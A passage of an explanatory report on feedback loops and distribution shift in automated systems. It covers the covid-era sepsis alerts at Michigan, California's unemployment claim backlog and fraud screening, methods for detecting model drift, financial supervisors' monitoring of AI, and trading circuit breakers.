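| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which removed many of their healthier patients. That can explain a rise in the share of patients with an alert, but not a rise in the number of alerts. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the remaining patients would have produced only 953 alerts a day, or alerts for 14% of them. The additional 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker, or whose model inputs looked more like those of sepsis cases.

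Nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital reported getting far too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first covid-19 patient. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. That would be concept shift, since a fever that used to suggest a bacterial infection could now easily be a sign of covid-19.

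The alert counts do not prove this, because Wong and colleagues did not check which alerts were correct. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which 12% of the model's alerts were correct. If that rate also applied to the original 953 alerts, about 114 were correct. The correct share would then have fallen to 8% if none of the 410 additional alerts was correct, or risen to 38% if all of them were. The two papers also share an author, Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital committee responsible for the model, so they are not independent accounts of the decision to switch it off.

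Even correct alerts take up staff time. Alerts at the average hospital in the study rose from about 40 a day to 57 while nurses were already dealing with a new disease. Singh says in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses found the number of alerts "untenable". According to the same account, the study did not measure alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention to alerts because there are too many.

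Some evidence suggests that slow responses to alerts worsen outcomes. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of a different sepsis system, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. Staff may have responded faster to patients who were easier to treat, so speed may not account for the whole difference. But if overloaded staff reach alerts later, the alerts can become less useful even if they stay just as accurate.

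Switching off the alerts might also have done harm. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. The studies covered various systems, so this does not show that Michigan's patients lost a benefit of that size. Wong and colleagues wrote that sepsis warning systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably. Wong's team did not measure what happened to patients during the pause.

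### California's unemployment claims

In California, the overload lasted months. About 40,000 people a week normally apply for unemployment benefits there. During the first two months of the pandemic, an average of 500,000 a week did, according to *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022), a brief by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office. The Employment Development Department (EDD) used software to compare each application with government and employer records. Claims that fully matched could go through quickly, but staff had to review the rest by hand.

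This rule sent about 40% of applications to staff, often because of small discrepancies such as a slightly different spelling of a name. That meant about 16,000 reviews in a normal week, and 200,000 when there were 500,000 applications. Staff could review about 2,000 a day at the start of the pandemic, but between May and July 2020 they received an average of 24,000 a day. At those rates, the queue would grow by a million applications in about six and a half weeks.

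The reviews also found very little fraud. A team appointed by the governor estimated that staff uncovered one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review. If that rate held for 24,000 claims a day, staff would have found 48 fraudulent ones while the other 23,952 applicants waited.

The reported backlog peaked at 1.7 million claims in September 2020, but not all of them were waiting for EDD to act. The California State Auditor's *EDD's Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021) found that, of the about 685,700 claims in the department's public figure for mid-December, fewer than 20,000 were unpaid because EDD still had work to do. Many others were waiting for claimants to send in a form, or needed work that was not delaying a payment. The September peak may also have included many such claims. Still, more than 800,000 people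 who applied to the regular programme between April and September waited over three weeks for their first payment.

Some attempts to reduce the backlog took more staff away from it. EDD's most experienced claims staff had little time to process claims because they were training new employees. At the start of the surge, EDD's call centre answered less than 1% of calls. EDD quadrupled the centre's staff to more than 5,600, but many of them could not help callers.

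Unanswered calls can create a feedback loop when people call again. If 99% of calls fail to get through and 90% of those callers try again, each call leads on average to 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.89 more. The centre then receives about nine times as many calls as there are people who need help. The 90% is invented, and the auditor did not measure this effect, but the example shows how a high call count can exaggerate the number of people who need help.

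### The fraud behind the screening

EDD had good reason to worry about fraud, especially in a temporary federal programme for self-employed people. It had no employers' records to check, and applicants could claim payments for earlier weeks, so a first payment could be several thousand dollars. By December 2020, EDD had paid about $10.4 billion on claims that it later considered potentially fraudulent, out of $111 billion in total, according to the California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021). The Legislative Analyst's Office cites a later estimate of about $20 billion, 94% of it in the federal programme.

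In April 2020, EDD removed an alert that stopped payment when it had doubts about a claimant's identity, and about $1 billion of the $10.4 billion went out as a result. Managers wanted to pay people faster and believed that other safeguards would still stop those payments. They did not restore the alert until August. Meanwhile, EDD's software checked claims against employment records and flagged 840,000 possible cases of people claiming benefits while working, or of thieves using workers' identities. By the end of November, staff had found time to review only 113,000 of these cases, and EDD had kept paying many of the suspicious claims.

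The department then shifted to stopping payments in bulk. In September 2020, it had Bank of America freeze 344,000 benefit debit cards without a plan for unfreezing those of honest claimants. In October, it began requiring new applicants to prove their identity through ID.me, a service that compares a person's face with an identity document. This helped raise the share of new online claims that needed no manual work from about 57% to over 90%. But in the first eight weeks, about 20% of applicants believed to be legitimate could not verify their identity and had to apply by phone or on paper.

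In December, EDD hired Thomson Reuters to review nearly 10 million earlier claims for signs of fraud. The review flagged 1.1 million, and around the turn of the year EDD stopped payments on all of them without warning the claimants. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, more than 600,000 proved to be legitimate, but only after claimants had missed weeks of payments. At least 55% of the flags were wrong. As with the bank's fraud detector, this was largely because most claims were honest.

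The error rate took time to emerge. By 18 February 2021, only about 409,000 people had verified their identities and about 454,000 had not opened the email that asked them to, according to the Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it's still getting a handle on unemployment fraud*. Anyone judging the screening then might have concluded that most flags were right. But not all the unverified claims were fraudulent. The Legislative Analyst's Office points out that people whose benefits had already run out had little reason to respond, and others may have given up.

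The state auditor mainly criticised EDD for acting too late, because it had ignored warnings and kept paying claims from addresses it knew were suspicious, while the Legislative Analyst's Office argued that the department focused too much on fraud at the expense of honest claimants. These criticisms are compatible, because much of the screening came after the worst of the fraud. New claims in the federal programme had already dropped sharply after EDD's September change, which ended automatic payment for earlier weeks, although the auditor could not confirm that the change caused the drop.

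Lawmakers also received misleading figures on denied claims. EDD reported disqualifying or denying 705,000 claims between the start of the pandemic and the end of June 2021, while the Legislative Analyst's Office counted at least 3.4 million, according to KQED's *Why Are California Unemployment Checks So Hard to Get*. EDD said it had interpreted the reporting requirement differently.

### One-way overloads and closed loops

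Orders, alerts and reviews all moved from software to someone with limited capacity, but they grew in different ways.

| Case | What moved upward | How it grew | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders based on recent sales | Orders | Each firm added stock-building of its own | No |
| Orders during rationing | Orders | Shops ordered more as the wholesaler filled less | Yes |
| Sepsis alerts | Alerts | More of the remaining patients set them off | None found |
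| California's manual reviews | A backlog of claims | More claims arrived each day than staff could review | Not in the review rule, but possibly around it |

In a one-way overload, the damage depends on the size and length of the surge. Sepsis alerts did not make more patients look septic, and a longer queue of claims did not directly make more people lose their jobs. But a backlog can last long after the surge ends. If staff can review 10,000 claims a day and 8,000 new ones arrive, a backlog of 1.7 million takes 850 days to clear. Cutting arrivals to 2,000 a day reduces this to about 213 days, which is why automating more of California's identity checks could clear the backlog much sooner.

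During rationing, by contrast, orders keep rising even if customers' needs stay the same, so adding capacity may not be enough unless shops also have a reason to stop inflating their orders. For example, a wholesaler could divide its stock according to last year's sales instead of current orders, which would immediately set κ to zero without any extra stock.

California may also have had a slower loop that ran through managers' decisions. The backlog led EDD to remove checks, which let some fraud through. In response, it stopped payments in bulk, which created more verification work. When it later froze 345,000 disability claims, calls to the department surged and many went unanswered, according to LAist. This looks like a damping loop that overshoots, with each correction causing a new problem. But managers made a separate decision at each stage, and the design of the federal programme would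 have attracted fraud anyway.

A larger loop could run through the economy. Unemployed people who receive no benefits spend less, so businesses may lay off more workers, who then apply for benefits too. *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2022) concludes that the failures delayed payments to roughly 5 million workers and held back the economy. To estimate κ for this loop, researchers would need to know how much spending the delays prevented and how many jobs depended on it.

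## Detecting the change in time

California's unemployment agency stopped payments on 1.1 million claims months before anyone could tell that at least 55% of the fraud flags were wrong. How early a firm or agency can notice such a failure depends on what it monitors. It can compare the data going into a model with older data, or compare the model's predictions with outcomes. It can run either check monthly, or continuously with an alarm that accumulates evidence daily.

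### Comparing inputs

Lenders often use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the mix of recent applicants with the mix in the training data. The lender sorts applicants into groups and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) · ln(a/e),

where e is a group's expected share, taken from the training data, and a is its actual share now. Suppose office workers, shop workers and restaurant workers made up 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants in the training data, and this month they make up 20%, 30% and 50%.

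| Group | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.30 | −0.92 | 0.275 |
| Shop workers | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restaurant workers | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.275 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.55 |

The last two factors always have the same sign, so a growing group and a shrinking group both add to the index. As a rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a reason for alarm, but these thresholds don't adjust for sample size. With ten groups, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.09 for 100 new applicants and about 0.0009 for 10,000.

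The index also reacts slowly if the lender calculates it over a long period. If the mix changes overnight from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50, a PSI based on the last 30 days exceeds 0.25 only on day 21, because until then too many of the applicants applied before the change. A PSI based on the last seven days exceeds it on day 5, but is noisier because it covers fewer applicants.

More seriously, pure concept shift leaves the PSI at zero. In the delivery example, the disappearance of the town's traffic would have given a PSI of 0 for the two areas, although it raised the average error slightly more than the rise in village orders, which would have given 0.88. A high PSI can also be a false alarm if the model is just as accurate for the groups that have grown.

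*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019), an early benchmark of shift detectors, tested more sophisticated comparisons of inputs, mainly on images. An image has hundreds or thousands of pixels, too many to compare one by one, so most of the detectors first condensed each image to a few numbers. The best method overall took the scores that a trained classifier gave each image and tested each score separately for a change in distribution. Small shifts, or shifts that affected only a few images, took more data to detect. Like simpler comparisons, these detectors would not help if only the correct labels changed, as in the earlier example of the swapped cat and dog labels. The size of a detected shift also does not show how much harm it does, as Bishi and colleagues found with traffic forecasts.

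### Tracking errors

A firm that compares predictions with outcomes can detect both kinds of shift, but only once it has the outcomes, which can take weeks for card fraud and months for loans. Detection takes this label delay plus the time needed to gather enough outcomes to rule out chance.

The outcomes that arrive first can also be unrepresentative. In the fraud example, the lockdown left the detector's catch rate at 90% but quadrupled its false flags on honest payments. Suppose victims report fraud within three weeks, but the bank confirms a payment as honest only after 60 days without a complaint. Almost every outcome confirmed in the first weeks is then a fraud, so these outcomes don't show the rise in false flags. Calls from honest customers whose payments the bank had blocked would probably reveal it much sooner.

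Lenders can shorten the wait by tracking an early sign, such as a missed first instalment, instead of the final outcome. This works only if the sign still predicts that outcome. During the pandemic, many lenders let borrowers pause their payments, and instalments skipped with permission did not count as missed. A monitor that counts missed instalments could therefore show an improvement just as borrowers were losing their jobs.

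Retraining can also hide a change, as it did for the chain of shops, where the forecast matched sales that the forecast itself had raised. To notice this feedback, a firm would have to keep an old model running alongside the new one or track how far its forecasts had moved.

### An alarm that accumulates evidence

A cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, adds up errors that are each too small to stand out. Suppose a shop forecasts sales of 100 packs a day and is usually off by about 20 (one standard deviation). Each day it

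1. takes the error, actual sales minus the forecast,
2. subtracts an allowance, here 10 packs, so that ordinary errors tend to pull the sum down,
3. adds the result to the running sum,
4. resets the sum to zero if it is negative, and
5. raises the alarm if the sum exceeds a set level, here 100.

In this example a lockdown begins on day 4.

| Day | Error | Error minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
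| 1 | −10 | −20 | 0 |
| 2 | +25 | +15 | 15 |
| 3 | −5 | −15 | 0 |
| 4 | +45 | +35 | 35 |
| 5 | +20 | +10 | 45 |
| 6 | +55 | +45 | 90 |
| 7 | +35 | +25 | 115 (alarm) |

The alarm goes off on the fourth day of the lockdown. A simpler alarm that reacts only to a single error of more than 60 packs (three standard deviations) would stay silent all week.

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. If daily errors are independent and normally distributed, the averages are roughly as follows.

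| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Delay if sales rise by 20 packs | Delay if sales rise by 40 packs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4 months | 6 days | 3 days |
| 100 | 2.5 years | 10 days | 4 days |
| 160 | 52 years | 16 days | 6 days |

Going from 100 to 160 makes false alarms about 20 times rarer and adds only about 60% to the delay. But real errors on successive days can be related, for example when a heatwave pushes sales up for a week, and false alarms then come more often than the table shows. More monitors also mean more false alarms. A bank that runs 1,000 monitors, each with a false alarm every 2.5 years, gets about one false alarm a day, and its staff may come to ignore the alarms.

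### Testing every day

Most statistical tests assume that someone looks at the data once. If a lender tests for a change every day and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm within two weeks, assuming that each day's data are independent.

*Tracking the Risk of a Deployed Model and Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) avoids this with bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit. Its test also ignores harmless shifts, such as a change in the mix of loan applicants that does not make a lender's model much worse. Suppose the lender can be confident that the model's error rate on old loans was at most 11%, and it will tolerate a rise of two percentage points. The test raises the alarm only when the lender can be confident that the error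 rate on new loans is above 13%. These bounds are wider than those of a one-off test, so the alarm needs more data. Like any method that tracks errors, the test also has to wait for outcomes.

A forecaster can also respond to errors without declaring an alarm. Instead of a single number, it can give a range, such as 80 to 120 packs, that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Conformal inference sets the width of the range from the size of past errors. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the width after every outcome by the rule

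α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the intended share of misses, α_t is the share used to set the range on day t, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and err_t is 1 for a miss (the outcome fell outside the range) and 0 for a hit (it fell inside). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.005, which narrows the range slightly, so it takes nine hits to undo one miss. Starting from 0.1, three misses in a row bring α_t below zero, and the range then covers every possible value.

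The rule guarantees a long-run share of misses close to α for any data, even if people's behaviour changes repeatedly. With these settings, the share over T days differs from 10% by at most 19/T. This is less than two percentage points over 1,000 days but 19 points over 100 days, so the guarantee is weak for the first weeks of a lockdown. The method could miss often in those weeks and compensate with overly wide ranges later. Still, a range that suddenly widens is a useful warning that recent forecasts have been unreliable.

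### Detecting harm without outcomes

When outcomes take months to appear, the most promising option is to estimate a model's errors from its inputs alone. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's approach to do this in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, then monitor whether the share of cases with predicted large errors rises.

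*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between models to detect harmful shifts. Many different models can fit the same training data about equally well. They mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs but diverge on unfamiliar ones, where the training data do not determine the answer. The monitor measures how far these alternative models disagree with the model in use, first on held-out old data and then on new cases, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new cases is unusually high. In tests on standard benchmarks and hospital records, it gave few false alarms when the shift did not worsen the model's performance.

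Both methods can detect covariate shift but not pure concept shift. If restaurant workers apply for loans in the same numbers and with the same incomes as before, but now lose their jobs a month later, the second model still predicts the same errors and the alternative models still agree as much. No method that uses only these inputs can detect the change, because the inputs are the same as before. The lender has to add an input that does differ, such as data on restaurant closures, or pay to obtain some outcomes early.

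Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use outcomes but try to separate mild shifts from dangerous ones. Their monitor works like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets that new cases will look unusual, at odds that would be fair if nothing had changed. If nothing has changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on, so a stake of 20 is good evidence of a change. As the mix of inputs drifts, the monitor reweights the old data to match it. A mild covariate shift then causes no alarm, but concept shift, or inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting, still can. This would suit a retailer or a grid operator, but a lender would get the alarm about as late as from any other method that needs outcomes.

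### What one firm cannot see

Even perfect monitoring of a shop's own sales records could not show whether a rise in demand is local or nationwide, because the records look the same in both cases. The right response depends on which it is. Suppose a shop is selling 40 packs a day more than forecast. A rival down the road may have closed, in which case ordering more is right. Or people across the country may be stocking up, in which case fifty similar orders are about to reach the same wholesaler.

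Combining the records of many firms would make detection much faster. Suppose sales rise by only 10 packs a day in each of fifty shops. With the allowance of 10 and an alarm level of 100, a single shop's alarm would take about 38 days on average to go off. If the shops' errors are normally independent, the typical error of their average is 20/√50 = 2.8 packs. A rise of 10 is three and a half times that error, so an alarm of the same design goes off in about two days. If the errors normally have a correlation of 0.1, the fifty shops are equivalent to eight or nine independent ones, and the alarm takes about six days.

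A wholesaler that compares its customers' orders already has something like this pooled record. In finance, competitors have good reasons not to show each other their positions, so a regulator is the natural choice to keep the record. Kohli's fragility index is one proposal for what a regulator could calculate.

### What supervisors collect

So far, financial supervisors mostly collect data on who uses AI, and they do so too rarely to detect a sudden change. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) reports that fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. Most reporting by firms was voluntary. Only a few authorities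 collected information on whether AI makes markets move together, and some of those simply asked firms to rank herding against other risks.

The FSB could find no direct indicator of such correlation, such as a measure of how firms' AI models interact or the results of a stress test. It proposes three indirect ones:

- how many firms use each of the popular pre-trained models, or the same training data
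- whether prices become more volatile or more correlated in the markets where AI use grows
- how much trading, lending and allocation of investments AI systems carry out without human intervention

Each of the three indicators has weaknesses, some of which the FSB points out. Some firms that adapt an outside supplier's model report it as the supplier's, while others report it as their own, so a count could miss firms that share a model. A statistical link between AI use and volatility may not be causal, and a model of that link can break down when market conditions change. A supervisor's monitor would then fail in a crisis for the same reason as the systems it monitors. None of the indicators directly measures volatility targets or loss limits, which caused most of the market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation.

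In a working paper cited by the FSB, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, in the variance of returns and in the gap between buying and selling prices. An outage takes the tool away from everyone at once, so its effects give a rough measure of how much traders rely on it, but they do not show whether those traders would all sell together in a panic. The FSB says there is still little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI affect market outcomes.

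Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) take a more urgent view in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*. The report comes from the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole. They rank eleven features of AI by how much each could add to those risks, with the difficulty of monitoring first, model uniformity third and speed fifth. They write that a supervisor with conventional tools "will be blind to emerging risks" from systems based on deep learning or reinforcement learning.

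Cecchetti and colleagues want supervisors to track leverage and the links between firms across the whole financial system, which would cover much of what the FSB's indicators leave out. They also propose that supervisors build their own AI systems, because supervisors who depend on commercial tools might end up relying on the industry's assurances, as they did with complex derivatives before 2008. Few authorities can afford this alone, so Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that European authorities pool their resources, particularly if they need to test models before firms may use them.

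Cecchetti and colleagues argue for an "arms race" with the private sector, but a precedent they mention in a footnote weakens their case. Supervisors never caught up with high-frequency traders, with no apparent consequences for the system as a whole. Cecchetti and colleagues expect AI to be different because firms will use it far more widely. That forecast is plausible, but supervisors would bear the expense of keeping up even if it proved wrong.

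In 2026 the FSB turned to what firms themselves should do, publishing a draft of twelve "sound practices" on 10 June, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), and the final report on 15 October. The practices most relevant to detection concern performance. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the final report, describes a recommendation that firms test and continuously monitor each AI application in proportion to its importance and risk.

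The FSB's final report strengthened the draft's advice on AI agents. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the report's warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. A comparison of inputs would miss errors caused by these changes. If a bank gives its payment agent a new tool, the agent may treat the same customers differently, so the bank would need to monitor what the agent does as well as the data it receives.

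These practices are advice for boards and senior managers and are not intended to set an international standard, according to slides for the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). GFMA (2026), the trade body for global financial markets, asked the FSB to keep to broad principles and not let its examples become prescriptions. Even if every bank followed the advice, each would monitor only its own systems, and someone would still have to combine the results. The FSB's priorities for 2027 include further work on AI, with a detailed programme due early that year, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026).

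### Detection time against cascade time

An alarm is useful if it comes before a loop has done most of its damage. The time available depends on how long each trip round the loop takes. Suppose κ is 0.8 and the alarm comes four days after the original shock. If each trip takes a week, only the shock itself has happened by then, which is 20% of the final total. If each trip takes a day, 67% of the total has happened after four trips. If each trip takes a minute, almost all of it has happened.

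The table compares how fast some of the events described earlier unfolded with the earliest sign someone could have found in data that existed at the time.

| Event | Speed | Earliest useful sign |
|---|---|---|
| Crypto liquidations, October 2025 | $2.1 billion of positions closed on one exchange in 12 minutes | Traders' leverage, before prices fell |
| Flash crash, May 2010 | 13 minutes from the start of the sell program to the trading pause | Shrinking offers to buy, within those minutes |
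| Inverse VIX products, February 2018 | One day | Size of the products, months before |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023 | More than $40 billion of withdrawal requests in a day | Withdrawals, within hours |
| Sepsis alerts, spring 2020 | 43% more alerts within about six weeks | Daily number of alerts, within two or three weeks of the first covid-19 case |
| California's manual reviews, 2020 | Up to 22,000 more claims a day than staff could review | Claims received and reviewed, within days |
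| California's bulk fraud flags, winter 2020–21 | 1.1 million claims stopped around the turn of the year | Identity checks, still misleading after about seven weeks |

In the fastest events, no person could have read an alarm and decided what to do in time. The five-second pause in the flash crash came soon enough because the exchange's software detected the problem and applied a rule that people had agreed on beforehand. A supervisor relying on annual data could not have helped during the crash.

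Monitoring in markets can detect the danger before the shock if it tracks the conditions that make a cascade possible. The inverse VIX products are the clearest case, because their purchases were predictable. Someone who calculated each week how much they would have to buy after a given rise, and compared that with the usual trading volume, could have seen the danger growing throughout 2017. The comparison would still have understated the danger if it used market depth from calm days, because κ rises as buyers and sellers withdraw. Leverage and loss limits also build up slowly, so they suit a supervisor's timetable better than prices do.

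Hospitals and public agencies have more time, and some of their best signals don't depend on outcomes. A hospital can count its sepsis alerts every day without knowing which were correct. EDD could have compared the number of claims it received with the number its staff reviewed, and would have seen within days that the queue could only grow. The main problem with the reviews was that EDD had no quick way to review more claims or send fewer of them to staff, rather than that it detected the change late. With the bulk fraud flags, by contrast, counting could not show how many were wrong, and EDD stopped the payments before it asked claimants to prove who they were. If it had first checked a random sample of 1,000 flagged claims, it could have estimated the error rate to within about three percentage points, not including the uncertainty from claimants who never replied, while it kept paying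 the other 1,099,000.

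## Circuit breakers and fallback rules

When a cascade takes only minutes, people have to plan the response to an alarm beforehand. The plan may be a circuit breaker, a rule that halts or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a set level, or a fallback rule, a simpler or more cautious procedure that takes over when the main system seems unreliable. Either one does some harm if it is triggered when nothing is wrong, so designers have to decide how much evidence should trigger it.

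### When to switch

Suppose a model's errors cost a firm 1 a day in normal times and 10 a day after a shift, while a fallback costs 4 a day either way. If p is the chance that a shift has happened, the expected daily cost of keeping the model is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 10 = 1 + 9p.

This exceeds 4 when p is above one third, so the firm should switch then, even if the model is more likely than not to be fine.

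With n for the model's normal cost, s for its cost after a shift and f for the cost of the fallback, the threshold is

p = (f − n) / (s − n).

If a shift would cost 100 a day instead of 10, the threshold drops from 33% to 3%. If the shift cost stays at 10 but the firm improves its fallback to cost 2 a day, the threshold drops to 11%, so the firm can act on weaker evidence. But if the fallback costs more than the broken model, no evidence can justify switching. In the French electricity test, treating every day as a Saturday was less accurate than keeping the unadjusted model, even during lockdown.

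An alarm does not always push p, the probability of a shift, over the threshold for switching. Suppose a detector goes off on 90% of days after a shift and on 2% of normal days. If the firm put the chance of a shift at 1% before the alarm, the alarm raises it to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0198) = 31%, which is below the threshold, so the firm should keep the model. If news of a lockdown abroad had already raised the estimate to 2%, the alarm would raise it to 48%, enough for the firm to switch.

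### What makes a good fallback

A fallback should rely on fewer assumptions than the model and must not rely on any that the shift has broken. The shop's software could cap every order at twice the usual amount, regardless of recent sales. On the night after the lockdown announcement, the fifty shops would then have ordered 10,000 packs instead of 26,250. The only assumption behind the cap is that a shop rarely needs more than double its normal order. If customers needed three times as much for months, shelves would stay empty until someone lifted the cap.

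The firm also has to test the fallback in advance and at full scale. California's fallback for doubtful unemployment claims was manual review, which could not keep up with the surge in claims in 2020. Running the fallback on a few ordinary days each year shows whether it still works and what it costs. The firm can also run it on records from past shocks to roughly estimate its cost in a crisis, though the next crisis may be different.

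Without a rule for switching back, a firm can switch too often or stay on the fallback too long. If the only threshold is one third and the estimate alternates daily between 30% and 36%, the firm switches every day. Using the fallback at 36% saves 0.24 a day, and using the model at 30% saves 0.30, so the firm loses money if each switch costs 1. It could avoid this by moving to the fallback only above 40% and returning to the model only below 20%. The correction that the French forecasters borrowed from Italy stayed in place too long, continuing after Italian demand had recovered.

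To find out when the model is reliable again, the firm can keep it running in the background and compare its predictions with outcomes. A lender can't do this if its fallback is to refuse every application, because it then makes no new loans to learn from.

### How a trading halt can help

American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close. Trading stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day if it reaches 20%.

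Price limits apply to one share or fund at a time. The exchange rejects trades too far from the average price of the last five minutes. For most large companies' shares, the limit is 5% in the middle of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A halt in the selling loop described earlier helps if it lowers κ. If the same sellers and buyers come back afterwards, it changes nothing, because the sellers still need to sell. Suppose frightened buyers have withdrawn so many offers that market depth is 55% of normal. κ is then 0.91, and every further 1% of bad news causes a fall of 11%. If depth recovers to 80% during a 15-minute halt, κ drops to 0.63 and the same news causes a fall of 2.7%. Investors can also use the time to find cash for margin calls, which reduces forced sales.

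This works only if everyone stops together. In May 2010, firms that paused their own software while trading continued left other sellers without buyers.

### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, the S&P 500 dropped by about 5% in the first minutes of trading. The drop was too small to trigger a market-wide halt, but SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the pauses were in funds.

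Arbitrage normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. That morning, many of those shares had not started trading or were paused, so traders could not tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves against losses. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down by about a quarter at one point. The pauses could also delay the recovery. When a fund resumed trading at a price that was far too low, the exchange set the new limits around that price, so a rapid return to the right level could trigger another pause. The exchanges later changed how they reopen a share after a pause.

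China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day. On 7 January it fell by 5% within about a quarter of an hour, and its loss reached 7% within a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

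The American breaker had its first real test under the 2013 rules in March 2020, when it stopped trading four times.

| Date | Time of halt (New York) | Fall in the S&P 500 by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

Trading resumed each time, and the index never reached the 13% level. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and calmed the market. Its members run or use the breaker, so they were not neutral, and nobody can say how far prices would have fallen without it. The Federal Reserve also announced huge support for markets in the same weeks.

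The trigger levels probably explain part of the difference between the two countries. Chinese shares had fallen by more than 5% on several days in the summer of 2015, so the breaker was likely to stop trading often. The S&P 500 had not lost 7% in a day since 2008. After a first halt, a further fall of two percentage points was enough to close the Chinese market, while the American market had to fall another six points to trigger a second halt.

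### The magnet effect

The prospect of a halt can also cause the price fall that triggers it. Investors who need to sell that day have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their sales push the price towards the threshold for a halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

A circuit breaker can lead investors to sell before it triggers. Consider an investor who must raise cash by the evening. If she waits and trading continues, she expects a price 0.5% better. If she waits and a halt traps her, she loses 5%, because she has to borrow at short notice or sell later at a much lower price. Selling now is better once the chance of a halt exceeds 0.5 / (0.5 + 5), or about 9%. Her sale then raises that chance for everyone else, as a withdrawal does in a bank run. Subrahmanyam made an argument of this kind in a 1994 model, and Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a related result in *The Dark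 Side of Circuit Breakers*. In their model, simply having a breaker makes prices lower and more volatile as the market nears the trigger.

The best-known evidence for the magnet effect comes from China in January 2016, when the index fell quickly after each pause. But investors had other reasons to sell, because the currency was weakening and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. After the regulator suspended the breaker, shares rose on 8 January and then fell by about 5% on 11 January, so the market could fall sharply without one.

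Studies disagree on whether price limits on single shares attract prices. Cho and colleagues (2003) found that prices in Taiwan sped up as they approached the upper daily limit, but found weaker evidence of this for the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no such effect in Spain. The cost of being trapped may explain the difference. In Spain, a share that hit its limit resumed trading after an auction of a few minutes, so an investor who missed the chance to sell did not wait long. In the example above, reducing the cost from 5% to 0.5% would raise the threshold from 9% to 50%.

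The working group also found little sign of a magnet effect in March 2020, but three of the four halts came within five minutes of the opening, after most of the bad news had arrived overnight. Only on 18 March did investors have hours to watch the index approach a 7% fall. There is therefore little evidence on whether market-wide halts create a magnet effect, and the theory suggests that short halts with widely spaced trigger levels carry the least risk.

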